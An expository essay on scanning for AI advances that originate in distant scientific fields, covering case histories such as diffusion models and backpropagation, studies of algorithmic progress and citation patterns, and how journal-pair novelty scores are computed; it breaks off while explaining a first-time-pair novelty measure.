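# Detecting AI capability advances that arrive from distant scientific fields

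## What would it mean to detect an AI advance from a distant field?

Horizon scanning is the organised search for early signs of developments that could later matter, so that people can prepare for them. Governments do this routinely. *A Brief Guide to Futures Thinking and Foresight* (2025), from the UK Government Office for Science, takes its definition from a 2013 review in which Sir Jon Day called for officials to examine information systematically for threats and opportunities beyond the current Parliament. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), a research centre in Cambridge, ran a scanning project on possible AI breakthroughs that looked at neuroscience and statistics as well as hardware and algorithms.

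A search for AI advances has reason to include distant fields, because some AI methods began far from computer science. Diffusion models, which many image generators use, grew out of statistical physics. People monitoring AI for risks would want to know whether such a transfer becomes visible early enough to be useful, before it produces a dangerous capability.

A dangerous capability is something an AI system can do that could cause severe harm. In AI evaluation, the term goes back to *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), in which Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues listed nine, including cyber-offence, deception, help with acquiring weapons, and the ability to build further AI systems. They were concerned with harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. They distinguished capability from propensity, and called a model highly dangerous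 if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it pursues the wrong ends. They left generally useful skills, such as understanding text, off the list. This matters for scanning because the first visible effect of a borrowed method may well be an improvement in some general skill, with the danger becoming apparent only later.

People whose job is to measure AI systems can evidently misjudge the next eight months of progress, even with access to the systems. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), a report from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), provides a current example. The institute tested two OpenAI models against a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted vulnerability. With their cyber safeguards switched off for the test, both models broke in without human help in every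 completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, failed in every attempt. No model had managed the institute's easier simulation of a small, weakly defended company until April. The institute had expected the harder test to hold "for a lot longer", according to Shanklin's Engadget article, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026).

A method from a distant field would make it harder for developers to anticipate a new model's abilities. Shevlane and colleagues advise developers to study weaker models before training a stronger one and to forecast the new model's abilities from those of the old ones. Such forecasts assume continuity between models, so they should work best when the next model is a larger version of the current one. An unfamiliar method breaks that continuity. People who follow AI do not read the journals of the field it comes from, and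 the researchers who understand the method best are busy with their own subject and have no particular reason to think about AI.

We can measure the distance between two fields by counting co-citations. Two works, or two journals, are co-cited when they appear in the same reference list. Two fields are distant if papers from one are rarely co-cited with papers from the other. They may use the same equations and still be distant, if hardly any author draws on both. After a successful transfer, many papers cite both fields, which makes the two look close. A fair test of any warning method therefore has to measure distance as it stood before the transfer.

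### Invention as recombination

The expectation that AI advances will come from distant fields rests on the theory that invention works by recombination, which means joining existing ideas or methods that nobody had joined before. Ke, Pan and Mao (2025), in *The geography of novel and atypical research*, trace the theory to the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who in 1939 described innovation as combining resources such as technology, capital and people in new ways.

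Patent data seem to support his view. *Invention as a Combinatorial Process* (Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues, 2014) treated US patents from 1790 to 2010 as combinations of technologies and found that new combinations kept appearing at a steady rate. The Santa Fe Institute's *The language of invention* (2015) reports that most new patents combine existing ideas, even though fundamentally new core technologies have become rarer. Some of this result comes from the method, since an analyst who describes every patent by its technology codes will tend to see combinations. Still, it is plausible that most inventions combine existing technologies, and most of the research on unusual papers assumes that they do.

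Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, built the idea into a model of economic growth. New ideas come from crossing old ones, much as an agricultural research station crosses plant varieties, and each success joins the stock for further crossing. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an article from the newsletter New Things Under the Sun, works through an example. A stock of *n* ideas contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 100 ideas give 4,950. If one pair in a hundred yields a good idea, the first round of testing adds 49 ideas. The enlarged stock of 149 contains 11,026 pairs, of which 6,076 are new. Growth looks modest for several rounds, but in period six there are 153 million possible new ideas to test. At an assumed cost of $1 million per test, the entire US economy of 2020 could have paid for 21 million tests. From then on, the supply of combinations no longer limits progress. Weitzman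 concluded that the limit is the capacity to turn many possible ideas into usable ones.

A horizon scanner faces the same combinatorial problem. A list of 1,000 research topics contains 499,500 pairs, and an analyst who spent ten minutes on each would need more than 83,000 hours, or about forty working years. Doubling the list to 2,000 topics roughly quadruples the pairs, to 1,999,000, and three-way combinations of the original 1,000 exceed 166 million. A thousand topics is also a coarse division of science. The US patent office has more than 150,000 subclasses for technology alone, which makes over 11 billion pairs.

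These numbers would be less daunting if most pairs could be discarded immediately. In the model in Jones (2022), *Recipes and Economic Growth*, as interpreted in *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, researchers sort through the possibilities at no cost and spend money only on the promising ones. The same article quotes the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who thought that sterile combinations never even enter an inventor's mind. It contrasts this with a model by Agrawal, McHale and Oettl in which the ability to sort weakens as the number of possibilities grows. Which view is closer to the truth matters a lot for scanning, because a scanner cannot begin without an easy way to filter pairs. Novelty scores, which rate how unusual a paper's combination of references, keywords or phrases is, are an attempt at such a filter.

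*Recombinant uncertainty in technological search* (Fleming, 2001) provides the classic evidence on whether a filter for unusual combinations would pick out the important ones. Fleming treated the technology subclasses on a patent as its components, judged from earlier patents how familiar each combination was, and used later citations to measure the patent's usefulness. Unfamiliar combinations were less useful on average, but their results varied more, with more outright failures and more breakthroughs. Contrary to his prediction, heavy reuse of the same components eventually raised the variability as well, so familiar parts do not guarantee a predictable outcome.

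A group of inventions can have a worse average and still produce more breakthroughs if their value varies more. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the value of inventions follows a bell curve and that anything above 3 is a breakthrough. If familiar combinations average 0 with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 1, about one in 740 is a breakthrough. If unfamiliar ones average −0.2 with a standard deviation of 1.5, about one in 61 is. Breakthroughs are then about twelve times as common among unfamiliar combinations, but any single unfamiliar combination is still very unlikely to be one.

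A later article in MIT Sloan Management Review, *Breakthroughs and the 'Long Tail' of Innovation*, says it is largely a mistake to think breakthroughs are impossible to predict. Its argument supports a forecast about a whole process, namely that a company with more diverse teams should expect more failures and more breakthroughs. That forecast is useful to a manager, but much less useful to a scanner who has to decide which of several hundred unusual papers deserves a minister's attention.

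Sarah Kaplan and Keyvan Vakili offer a dissenting view of where breakthroughs come from. They found that truly new ideas with long-term potential need deep knowledge of a narrow domain, according to *Breakthroughs need in-depth knowledge, not just cross-collaboration, study shows* (2015). Kaplan said in that article that recombining existing knowledge "is only one piece of the puzzle". *The double-edged sword of recombination* explains that specialists who stay within a narrow domain may get locked into small improvements, but that without long work in one domain, nobody may find the openings at all. Both could be true of the same transfer if specialists develop the idea in its home field and people with broader knowledge bring it to another. But if Kaplan and Vakili are right about even a fair share of breakthroughs, a scan for unusual combinations will miss that share however well it works.

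### Source, bridge and demonstration

A transfer involves three events that could later be dated: the idea appears in its home field (the source), someone applies it to AI (the bridge), and an AI system shows the resulting capability (the demonstration).

When an AI advance begins in a distant field, almost nothing in the original paper shows that it is relevant to AI. The paper might appear in a physics journal, use the vocabulary of physics, and cite other physics papers. Thousands of similar papers will never have anything to do with AI, and a watcher could recognize this one as a source only in hindsight.

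The bridge is the first event to leave a trace of the transfer itself. For example, a paper may cite both AI and physics research, an unfamiliar term may appear in the abstract of an AI paper, or a physicist may join an AI group and publish some code. The trace can be faint, since a first attempt may work only on a toy problem. Several people may also build much the same bridge years apart, so anyone dating it has to choose between the first attempt and the first one that others adopted.

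Once an advance has been demonstrated by benchmark scores, a product, or a result like AISI's, it is hard to miss. If this happens in a pre-release test, the developer can still hold the model back, which is one of the responses to a worrying result that Shevlane and colleagues list. Other preparations, such as repairing vulnerable software across an economy, have to start earlier.

What a watcher can hope to do depends on which of these events have already happened. Once the bridge exists, the watcher can try to notice it, largely by comparing reference lists and texts. A computer can do this at scale, and anyone can check the result.

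Judging whether the transfer matters is a separate task from noticing it, and Fleming's result suggests why it is harder. Unfamiliar combinations produce more failures and more breakthroughs, and the two may look alike on the day of publication. Cuhls (2019), in *Horizon Scanning in Foresight*, describes scanning as a search for signals that often omits interpreting them, and notes that it has lately become an automated exercise that ends once the information is delivered. New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet tells its officials that findings add value only after someone has interpreted them. It also warns that scanners' own biases may lead them to leave out important things. Noticing a transfer therefore also takes some judgement, because somebody has to decide which fields to watch.

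Predicting a transfer that nobody has yet made is the most ambitious task. It requires searching all possible pairs of ideas, while the other two tasks involve only combinations that researchers have already tried. A correct prediction would give the longest warning. Success at one task is weak evidence of success at another. For example, a program that reliably finds papers joining AI to neuroscience may be unable to tell which of them will matter, let alone predict the next pairing.

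### How to score an alarm

Studies of which papers turn out to matter mostly measure importance by citations. They define a hit paper as one among the most cited of its year, but some set the cutoff at the top 1 percent and others at 5 or 10, so a result at one cutoff may not hold at another. Citations also reflect other researchers' attention, and a hit paper may have no dangerous use. Timing is another difficulty because, as Ke and colleagues point out, a paper's novelty is fixed when it is written, while its impact emerges later from how other scientists receive it.

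Suppose that 10,000 papers a year join AI to some distant field, and that ten of them will eventually lead to a dangerous capability. The base rate, the share of all the papers that lead to such a capability, is then 0.1 percent. A program flags 500 papers, including eight of the ten. Its recall, the share of the ten that it flags, is 80 percent. Its precision, the share of flagged papers that are among the ten, is 1.6 percent. That is sixteen times better than picking papers at random, but someone still has to read 492 false alarms. A stricter setting might flag only 50 papers and catch three of the ten, which raises precision to 6 percent but cuts recall to 30 percent. Accuracy, the share of all papers classified correctly, is not a useful measure here, because a program that never flagged anything would score 99.9 percent.

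Lead time is the time between a usable warning and the event it warns of. Suppose one of the eight papers appears in January 2027 and the demonstration follows in January 2030. A program that needs only the reference list can flag the paper on the day it comes out, three years ahead. A program that waits for two years of citations can flag it only one year ahead. If analysts then take six months to review the 500 flagged papers, that year shrinks to six months, because no one can act on a warning until it has been reviewed.

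## How often have AI advances come from outside AI?

Several of the best-known methods in AI have roots in physics, psychology or engineering, but most of the measured progress in language models since 2012 seems to come from work inside the field. Nobody has counted the borrowed ideas that failed, so the success rate is unknown. The successes still show how an idea moves into AI from another field and how long each stage can take.

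### Diffusion models

A diffusion model makes an image by starting with random noise and removing it a little at a time. The method draws on nonequilibrium physics, the branch of statistical physics that studies systems that are still changing, such as a drop of ink spreading through water.

Sohl-Dickstein, Weiss and colleagues made the link to AI in March 2015 with *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics*. They were trying to get round an old difficulty in modelling complicated data. A program that generates realistic images needs, in effect, a probability for every possible image. One can define these probabilities very flexibly by choosing any non-negative function φ(*x*) and dividing it by a constant *Z* so that they add up to one. But calculating *Z* means adding up φ over every possible image, which usually takes far too long. Simple distributions such as the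 bell curve avoid this problem but cannot describe a photograph.

Their solution was to destroy the structure in the data slowly and train a neural network to undo the damage. Each step shrinks the image slightly and adds a little noise:

*x*ₜ = √(1 − βₜ) · *x*ₜ₋₁ + √βₜ · ε

Here *x*ₜ is the image after *t* steps, ε is noise drawn from a bell curve, and βₜ is a small number that sets how much noise to add. In the version that made the method famous in 2020, β rises from 0.0001 to 0.02 over 1,000 steps. Together, the shrinkage factors reduce the original image to about 0.6 percent of its strength, leaving almost pure noise. To generate a new image, the program starts from pure noise and applies the learned reverse steps.

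Two older results made this workable. The first, which Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues take from a 1949 paper by the mathematician William Feller, is that many diffusion processes have the same mathematical form in reverse. If each forward step adds a little bell-curve noise, each backward step is also a bell curve, and the network only has to estimate its mean and spread, so an otherwise intractable problem becomes ordinary curve fitting. The second is an equation that the physicist Christopher Jarzynski published in 1997. It relates the work done in driving a system from one state to another to the difference in free energy between the two states. By analogy, one can calculate the probability of an image by comparing how likely each of many noising paths is backwards and forwards, then averaging the results.

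Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues point out that machine-learning researchers already knew a version of Jarzynski's result as annealed importance sampling, from a 2001 paper by Radford Neal. Sohl-Dickstein and his colleagues were also familiar with physics. In a talk with the same title as the paper, Sohl-Dickstein, Weiss and colleagues (2017) listed other projects on the statistical mechanics of neural networks and on the inverse Ising problem, which comes from the physics of magnets.

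The 2015 experiments were modest. The team trained models on a two-dimensional spiral, strings of bits, handwritten digits, small photographs, and pictures of bark and dead leaves. Even so, Huszar (2015), in *Unsupervised Learning by Inverting Diffusion Processes*, called the paper one of his favourites at that July's International Conference on Machine Learning. Experts could evidently notice the link between the fields early, but calling a paper a favourite is not the same as predicting that its method would come to dominate image generation.

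Five years later, in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020) showed that diffusion models could generate high-quality samples, which, to their knowledge, nobody had shown before. Their model scored 3.17 on a standard set of small photographs, using a measure that compares the statistics of generated and real images (lower is better). The best rival they listed for the same task, a generative adversarial network, scored 3.26.

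Most of the changes in the meantime came from inside AI. Ho and colleagues had the network predict the noise in an image and trained it to minimise the squared error of that prediction. Under the exact theory, errors are weighted differently at different noise levels. Dropping those weights improved the score from 13.51 to 3.17, apparently because training then put more emphasis on the harder, noisier images. They also found a close connection to a method that Yang Song and Stefano Ermon had published in 2019, which generated images by Langevin dynamics, an idea from 1908 physics, so the final system drew on physics in two ways. The network also used self-attention and a way of encoding position from the transformer, a design that did not exist until 2017, so even an expert reader of the 2015 paper could not have known about these parts.

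Applications multiplied after that. *BGDB* (2024) credits latent diffusion models, introduced in 2022, with setting new standards, and describes Stable Diffusion, a variant that makes images from text prompts. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models in Six Simple Steps* (Turner, Diaconu and colleagues, 2024) lists video, proteins, materials and weather forecasting among other uses, and *Diffusion Models in Medical Image Inpainting* (2026) surveys how the models fill in missing parts of medical images. The date of the demonstration therefore depends on the capability in question, since convincing small images arrived in 2020, but 2022, seven years after the bridge, is a better choice for someone worried about photographs forged on request.

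### Earlier transfers and a recent one

In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield described a network of on–off neurons using the mathematics of magnetism. In the Ising model, which dates from the 1920s, each atom points up or down and influences its neighbours. Hopfield gave his network an energy of the same kind, *E* = −½ Σ *w*ᵢⱼ*s*ᵢ*s*ⱼ, where *s* is the state of a neuron and *w* the strength of a connection. He set the connections so that stored memories had low energy. Starting from a damaged memory, the network moves to states of lower energy until it reaches the complete one. Hopfield introduced this link to physics and demonstrated it in small simulations at the same time.

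David Ackley, Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski added temperature in 1985 with their Boltzmann machine, in which the probability of a state is proportional to *e*^(−*E*/*T*). Nineteenth-century physicists developed this formula for gases in equilibrium. In *Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics of Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, Salazar (2017) found in simulations that a trained machine of a simplified type also obeys a physical law about heat exchange. Boltzmann machines were slow to train, and Hinton and colleagues did not use stacks of the simplified type to train deep networks until 2006. Researchers later found that they could train deep networks without these stacks.

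Temporal-difference learning came partly from the psychology of animal learning. Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed in 1972 that animals learn in proportion to their surprise, meaning the gap between the reward they expected and the one they got. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed this into a rule for artificial networks in 1981, and Sutton published the general method in 1988. A program using it does not wait for the end of a game to learn. After each move it adjusts its estimate *V* of the old position *s* towards the immediate reward *r* plus its estimate of the new position *s*′:

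*V*(*s*) ← *V*(*s*) + α[*r* + γ*V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*)]

The constant α sets the speed of learning, and γ discounts later rewards. In the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon used the method to play backgammon almost as well as the best humans. The method drew on earlier work in AI as well as psychology, since Arthur Samuel's draughts program had used a similar technique in 1959.

Backpropagation, the standard way of training neural networks, is harder to classify. Around 1960 the engineers Henry Kelley and Arthur Bryson wanted to find the best flight paths. To learn how each control decision affected the final result, they worked backwards from the end of the flight. Backpropagation does the same with the layers of a network. Paul Werbos proposed something close to it in his 1974 thesis, but it became popular only after David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams published it in 1986. By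 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues were using it to read handwritten postcodes. The 1986 paper in *Nature* cites very few works, none of them from control theory. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams seem to have found the method independently, so perhaps we should call it a reinvention. Either way, a program comparing reference lists would have found no link to control theory in that paper.

A recent example is Muon, an optimiser (a rule for adjusting a network's weights during training) that Keller Jordan released in late 2024. It treats each layer's adjustment as a matrix and evens it out so that no single direction dominates. It does this quickly using Newton–Schulz iteration, a procedure that numerical analysts had worked out by the early 1970s. In July 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter language model that it had trained with a version of Muon. This large-scale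 demonstration came less than a year after Muon's release. But numerical linear algebra is close to machine learning, and Muon made training more efficient without producing any identifiable new ability.

| Method | What researchers carried over | Source | Bridge | Demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion models | Reversing a gradual diffusion | 1949 and 1997 | 2015 | 2020 (small images); 2022 (images from text) |
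| Hopfield networks | The energy of interacting magnets | 1920s | 1982 | 1982 |
| Boltzmann machines | Probabilities at thermal equilibrium | 19th century | 1985 | 2006 |
| Temporal-difference learning | Learning from surprise | 1972 | 1981 | 1992 |
| Backpropagation | Working backwards from a final cost | About 1960 | 1974 or 1986 | 1989 |
| Muon | Newton–Schulz iteration | Early 1970s | 2024 | 2025 |

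The gap between bridge and demonstration ranges from zero to 21 years, and some of that range comes from the choice of dates. For backpropagation, the gap is 15 years if the bridge is dated to 1974, but only three if it is dated to 1986. Six cases are far too few for an average, and recognition can also be slow in science generally.

### Progress from inside the field

Those six cases could give the impression that AI relies heavily on advances from other fields. Another approach is to start with AI's progress and work out what caused it.

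Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, did this for the training of language models. An earlier estimate held that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms had reduced the computation needed to reach a given performance by a factor of 22,000. They tried to rebuild that figure from its parts by taking a small modern model, swapping out one component at a time, and measuring how much more computation the model then needed to reach the same performance. Most components changed the amount by less than a factor of two. Together, all the changes they tested reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.9, although multiplying the individual gains would have predicted 21.7.

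Gundlach and colleagues next trained older and newer designs at a range of sizes to see whether the newer ones' advantage grew with scale. For most changes it did not, but it did for the move from LSTMs to transformers. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) processes a text one word at a time and carries a summary forward. A transformer uses attention, which lets each position in the text draw directly on other positions, and it can process all positions in parallel during training. The measured advantage of transformers was 7.9 times at a modest level of performance and 29 times at a better one. Extending the curves to 2023 computing budgets gave 352 times.

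The other change that mattered more at scale was the Chinchilla rebalancing, named after a DeepMind model. A developer with a fixed computing budget can train a larger model on less text or a smaller model on more text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues advised putting most of any extra computation into size, so that with ten times the computation, the model would grow about 5.5 times and the text only about 1.8 times. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that the two should grow equally, by a little over three times each. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that this correction gave a 3.7-fold gain by 2023.

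Together with a factor of 2.6 for everything else, the gains multiply to about 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer and the Chinchilla rebalancing account for 88 percent of this total, and the transformer alone for 72 percent. These figures are large extrapolations from experiments whose biggest transformer had 29 million parameters, and they depend on the slope of the LSTM curve, which few people have studied. The reconstruction also falls short of the original 22,000 by a factor of 6.5.

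Neither of the two big changes drew much on a distant field. Attention came from research on machine translation. Its name comes from psychology, but the calculation is a weighted average with little connection to psychological theory. The Chinchilla team trained several hundred models and fitted curves to the results. Kaplan is a theoretical physicist by training, and physicists are fond of power laws, so some outside influence may have come through the researchers, but they brought no particular result from physics.

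However, the 88 percent is a share of improvements since 2012, so it doesn't count methods imported earlier, even indispensable ones. For example, both the LSTMs and the transformers were trained with backpropagation, so it contributes nothing to the difference between them. The calculation also excludes image generation, where diffusion would feature prominently.

Better data may matter more than either algorithm, at least for small models. Patel and Han's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) combined training recipes and text collections from different years between 2019 and 2025. At the largest budget tested, newer data improved efficiency by a factor of 12 and newer recipes by a factor of 3.7. The comparison starts after the transformer was introduced, so it does not directly contradict Gundlach and colleagues. Patel and Han also think that model improvements mattered mainly by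 making very large training runs possible, which small experiments cannot show. Most of the data gains came from collecting and filtering web pages more carefully, which is engineering within AI, so this result also suggests that advances come mainly from inside the field.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 innovations used in the initial training of two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. It may be the best starting list for a proper count, because Barnett chose innovations that the developers had used, regardless of how famous they were or how colourful their origins. But he was studying how much computing power innovation requires, and he deliberately ignored the earlier research behind each item on the list. For byte-pair encoding, a way of splitting text into pieces, he cites a 2016 paper on translation, although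 Philip Gage had published the algorithm in 1994 as a method of data compression. To work out what share came from outside AI, someone would have to trace all 36 back in this way.

Scale also makes advances harder to spot early. Gundlach and colleagues warn that an innovation may look modest in small experiments, and that some could even reduce performance there and still help at scale. The transformer's inventors were well placed to see its value and had Google's computers, but a physicist with one graphics card may be unable to show that a promising idea matters.

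### Which fields do AI papers cite?

Citations give a broader but cruder picture of what AI researchers read. In *We are Who We Cite*, Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2023) examined about 77,000 papers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text and speech, and the 3.1 million citations in them. They sorted the cited papers into 23 broad fields. The share of citations going to computer science rose from about 54 percent in 1990 to 83 percent in 2020. Over the whole period, linguistics received 7.6 percent, mathematics 2.8 percent and psychology 2.6 percent.

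The share of NLP citations going to other NLP papers also rose, from one in twenty in 1980 to two in five by 2020. This partly reflects a young field building its own literature, and by 2022 NLP had only reached the average self-citation rate across all fields. Among citations to fields outside computer science, the share going to linguistics fell from 60 to 27 percent between 2000 and 2020, while the share going to mathematics grew. Wahle and colleagues suggest that this is likely because deep learning relies heavily on mathematics.

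They also report a diversity index, which is one minus the sum of the squares of each field's share of the citations. Their main result is that the index fell from 0.58 to 0.31. But their overall value of 0.57 for the citations NLP papers make is hard to reconcile with their report that 81.8 percent of those citations go to computer science, since the formula then cannot yield more than 0.33. Because of this discrepancy, the shares are safer evidence than the index.

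AI as a whole may have followed a similar path. In *The evolution of citation graphs in artificial intelligence research*, Frank, Wang and colleagues (2019) used publications from 1950 onwards to show that early AI researchers cited philosophy, geography and art heavily, whereas modern ones rely most on mathematics and computer science. Temporal-difference learning drew on the literature of psychology and cognitive science, but the project's web page, *Evolution of AI*, reports that AI's reliance on those fields has diminished.

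Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, analysed 106,622 papers from 13 leading AI conferences between 2000 and 2024. The diversity of disciplines hardly changed, but they report in their abstract that reliance on outside disciplines has grown. This fits their finding that most subfields cite themselves less than they used to, relative to their size. Machine learning had the most varied references, with about 30 percent of its citations going to statistical disciplines, including statistical physics.

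I would not lean heavily on the disciplinary labels in that study, which come from an automatic classification.

Those labels probably misclassify many papers on image processing, since they attribute more than 40 percent of the outside knowledge in computer vision to engineering disciplines such as computational mechanics and aerospace engineering.

*How Does Research Evolve?* (2026) found that even within AI, researchers in NLP, machine learning and computer vision cited their own communities 2.1 to 2.7 times as often as they would have by choosing papers at random. If ideas pass slowly between vision and language, those from physics journals probably take even longer to reach AI researchers.

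Citation counts may nevertheless understate how much AI draws on other fields. Once an AI paper has adopted an idea from another field, later authors can cite that paper instead of the original source, as Wahle and colleagues suggest may be happening in NLP. AI researchers also increasingly cite recent work. *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?* (2024) found that the average age of the works cited in AI papers fell by 43 percent between 2013 and 2022, compared with 4 percent in the rest of computer science. An AI paper is therefore unlikely to cite an equation from 1949, even if its method depends on it.

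### Selection bias in the case histories

People wrote the histories of diffusion models and the other imports in the table above because those imports worked, so we can't estimate from these cases how often imports succeed. If researchers tried 60 comparable imports and only these six succeeded, the success rate would be 10 percent, and a watcher could reasonably investigate each new import. If they tried 6,000, the rate would be 0.1 percent, and nearly every alarm about a new import would be false.

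Failed imports are hard to count because few people announce them and some are not clearly failures. In 2022 Yilun Xu and colleagues published Poisson flow models, which treat data points as electric charges and generate images by following the field lines. The method made good images, but diffusion models remain far more widely used. *Beyond Equilibrium* (2025) argues for basing generative models of complex systems on nonequilibrium physics. This proposal might start another successful transfer or lead nowhere, and the future of the 2015 diffusion paper was about as uncertain when it appeared.

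Hindsight also affects which fields we call distant. Thermodynamics may have been closer to machine learning than the title of the 2015 paper suggests. Machine-learning researchers had had access to Neal's version of Jarzynski's result for fourteen years, and Hopfield and Hinton had brought in statistical physics long before that. The two fields might have looked fairly close if measured by co-citation in 2014. The usual accounts of these transfers don't include such a measurement, so they can't show that the ideas came from a distant field by the standard a scanner would have to use.

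Tracing Barnett's 36 innovations to their origins would remove some of this bias and show what share of successful advances came from outside AI. But anyone scanning for such advances needs to know what share of outside ideas become successful advances, which could be tiny even if the first share were large. To estimate it, researchers would have to find every AI paper from a year such as 2015 that cited a field AI researchers rarely cited at the time, and track what became of each one, including those now forgotten.

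## How is an unusual combination measured, and do the measures work?

To find every AI paper from 2015 that cited a field AI researchers rarely cited, we need a numerical measure of "rarely". Novelty scores provide one. *A Review on the Novelty Measurements of Academic Papers* (Zhao and Zhang, 2025) covers 37 publications that define, propose or test these scores.

Anyone building a novelty score has to choose what counts as a piece of knowledge (such as a cited journal or a keyword), how to measure the distance between two pieces, and how to combine many distances into one number for the whole paper. The same paper can score as highly novel or ordinary depending on these choices.

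### Unusual pairs of journals

The best-known score comes from Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues' *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (2013), which studied 17.9 million papers. Their database covered 15,613 journals, or about 122 million possible pairs. For every pair of references in each paper, they recorded the two journals cited, then counted how often each pair of journals appeared across all reference lists from the same year.

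A raw count means little, because two popular journals will often appear in the same list by chance. To find out how often, Uzzi and colleagues had a computer shuffle the citations, swapping them between papers at random while preserving the number that each paper made and received and their spread over time. Repeated shuffling gives an average count for each pair and a standard deviation around it:

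*z* = (observed count − average shuffled count) / standard deviation

A positive *z* means that the pair is more common than expected by chance, and a negative *z* means that it is rarer. In 1980, for example, the chemistry journal *Tetrahedron* had a *z* of 21.55 with *Experientia* and −17.67 with *Life Sciences*.

A paper with 30 references contains 435 pairs, so it has 435 *z*-scores. Uzzi and colleagues reduce these to two numbers. The median measures how conventional the paper is overall. The 10th percentile, below which the most unusual tenth of the pairs fall, measures its novelty. They call novelty high if this second number is below zero. Most papers are very conventional. In the 1990s, half had a median above 99.5, and only 2.67 percent had a median below zero. Even so, 40.7 percent had high novelty, so a scanner using this cutoff alone would have to read about two papers in every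 five.

Journal pairs that cross a disciplinary boundary are also often not unusual. Only 40.1 percent of them had negative *z*-scores in the 1990s. Many disciplines evidently cite journals from neighbouring disciplines regularly.

The 10th percentile can miss the kind of paper a scanner wants to find. Suppose that 29 of a paper's 30 references are to machine learning and one is to physics. The physics reference appears in 29 of the 435 pairs, or 6.7 percent, so even if all 29 are extremely unusual, the 10th percentile falls among the ordinary machine-learning pairs. Replacing one machine-learning reference with a second physics reference would raise the share to 12.9 percent and move the 10th percentile into the unusual pairs. A single distant reference can hardly affect the 10th percentile once the list has more than 20 entries, and a researcher who borrows one mathematical trick may well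 cite only one textbook for it.

Shuffling millions of citations takes a lot of computing. In 2015 Lee, Walsh and Wang proposed a cheaper version, which needs only counts. Bornmann, Tekles and colleagues (2019), in *Do we measure novelty when we analyze unusual combinations of cited references?*, give the formula:

commonness = (*N*ᵢⱼ × *N*) / (*N*ᵢ × *N*ⱼ)

Here *N* is the number of reference pairs in all of a year's papers, *N*ᵢ and *N*ⱼ are the numbers of pairs that include journal *i* and journal *j*, and *N*ᵢⱼ is the number that include both. The formula is equivalent to dividing the observed count, *N*ᵢⱼ, by the expected count, *N*ᵢ × *N*ⱼ / *N*. Lee, Walsh and Wang also take the 10th percentile of these values across a paper's pairs, then the negative of its natural logarithm, so that a higher score means a more unusual paper.

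### A worked example

A hypothetical paper cites one article from each of four journals. A and B publish machine learning, C publishes statistics and D publishes statistical physics. In this example, the year's papers contain 10 million reference pairs, of which 200,000 involve A, 100,000 involve B, 50,000 involve C and 40,000 involve D. The expected number of A–B pairs is 200,000 × 100,000 / 10,000,000 = 2,000.

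The table compares the expected counts with invented observed ones. The *z*-scores use the same expected counts, with their square roots as standard deviations, to avoid the need for shuffling. Random shuffling would give roughly the same values.

| Journal pair | Expected | Observed | Commonness | *z*-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 2,000 | 10,000 | 5 | 179 |
| A–C | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2 | 32 |
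| B–C | 500 | 1,000 | 2 | 22 |
| C–D | 200 | 100 | 0.5 | −7 |
| A–D | 800 | 80 | 0.1 | −25 |
| B–D | 400 | 1 | 0.0025 | −20 |

The one observed B–D pair is the invented paper's own. With only six pairs, the 10th percentile is the lowest value, so Lee, Walsh and Wang's score is −ln(0.0025), or 5.99. That is very high, given that the highest score Bornmann and colleagues found among 23,206 biomedical papers was 6.96. On Uzzi and colleagues' measures, the paper has a 10th percentile of −25 and a median of about 8, so it is both novel and much less conventional than a typical paper.

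The paper is unusual by both measures, but for different reasons. Its strangest pair is B–D by commonness and A–D by *z*-score, even though A–D appeared 80 times that year and B–D appeared in no other paper. The measures differ because *z*-scores grow with the size of the journals. If a pair appears twice as often as expected, its *z* is 10 when the expected count is 100, and 100 when the expected count is 10,000, while its commonness is 2 in both cases. Commonness seems better suited to scanning, because someone looking for the first contact between two fields would care more about B–D. It also takes less computation.

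### First-time pairs and the need for hindsight

In *Bias against Novelty in Science* (2016), Wang, Veugelers and Stephan look for pairs of journals that no earlier paper had cited together. They also account for how difficult each new pair was to make. They consider a pair easy if other papers often cite each journal alongside the same third journals, which they call "common friends" in the LSE Impact Blog's *Bias against novelty in science* (2016).

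The score adds up the difficulty of all the new pairs in a paper:

*W* = Σ (1 − cosᵢⱼ)

cosᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity of two lists, one for each journal. Each list gives the number of times papers from the previous three years cited that journal together with each of the other journals. The similarity is 1 if the two lists have the same proportions and 0 if no journal was cited together with both.

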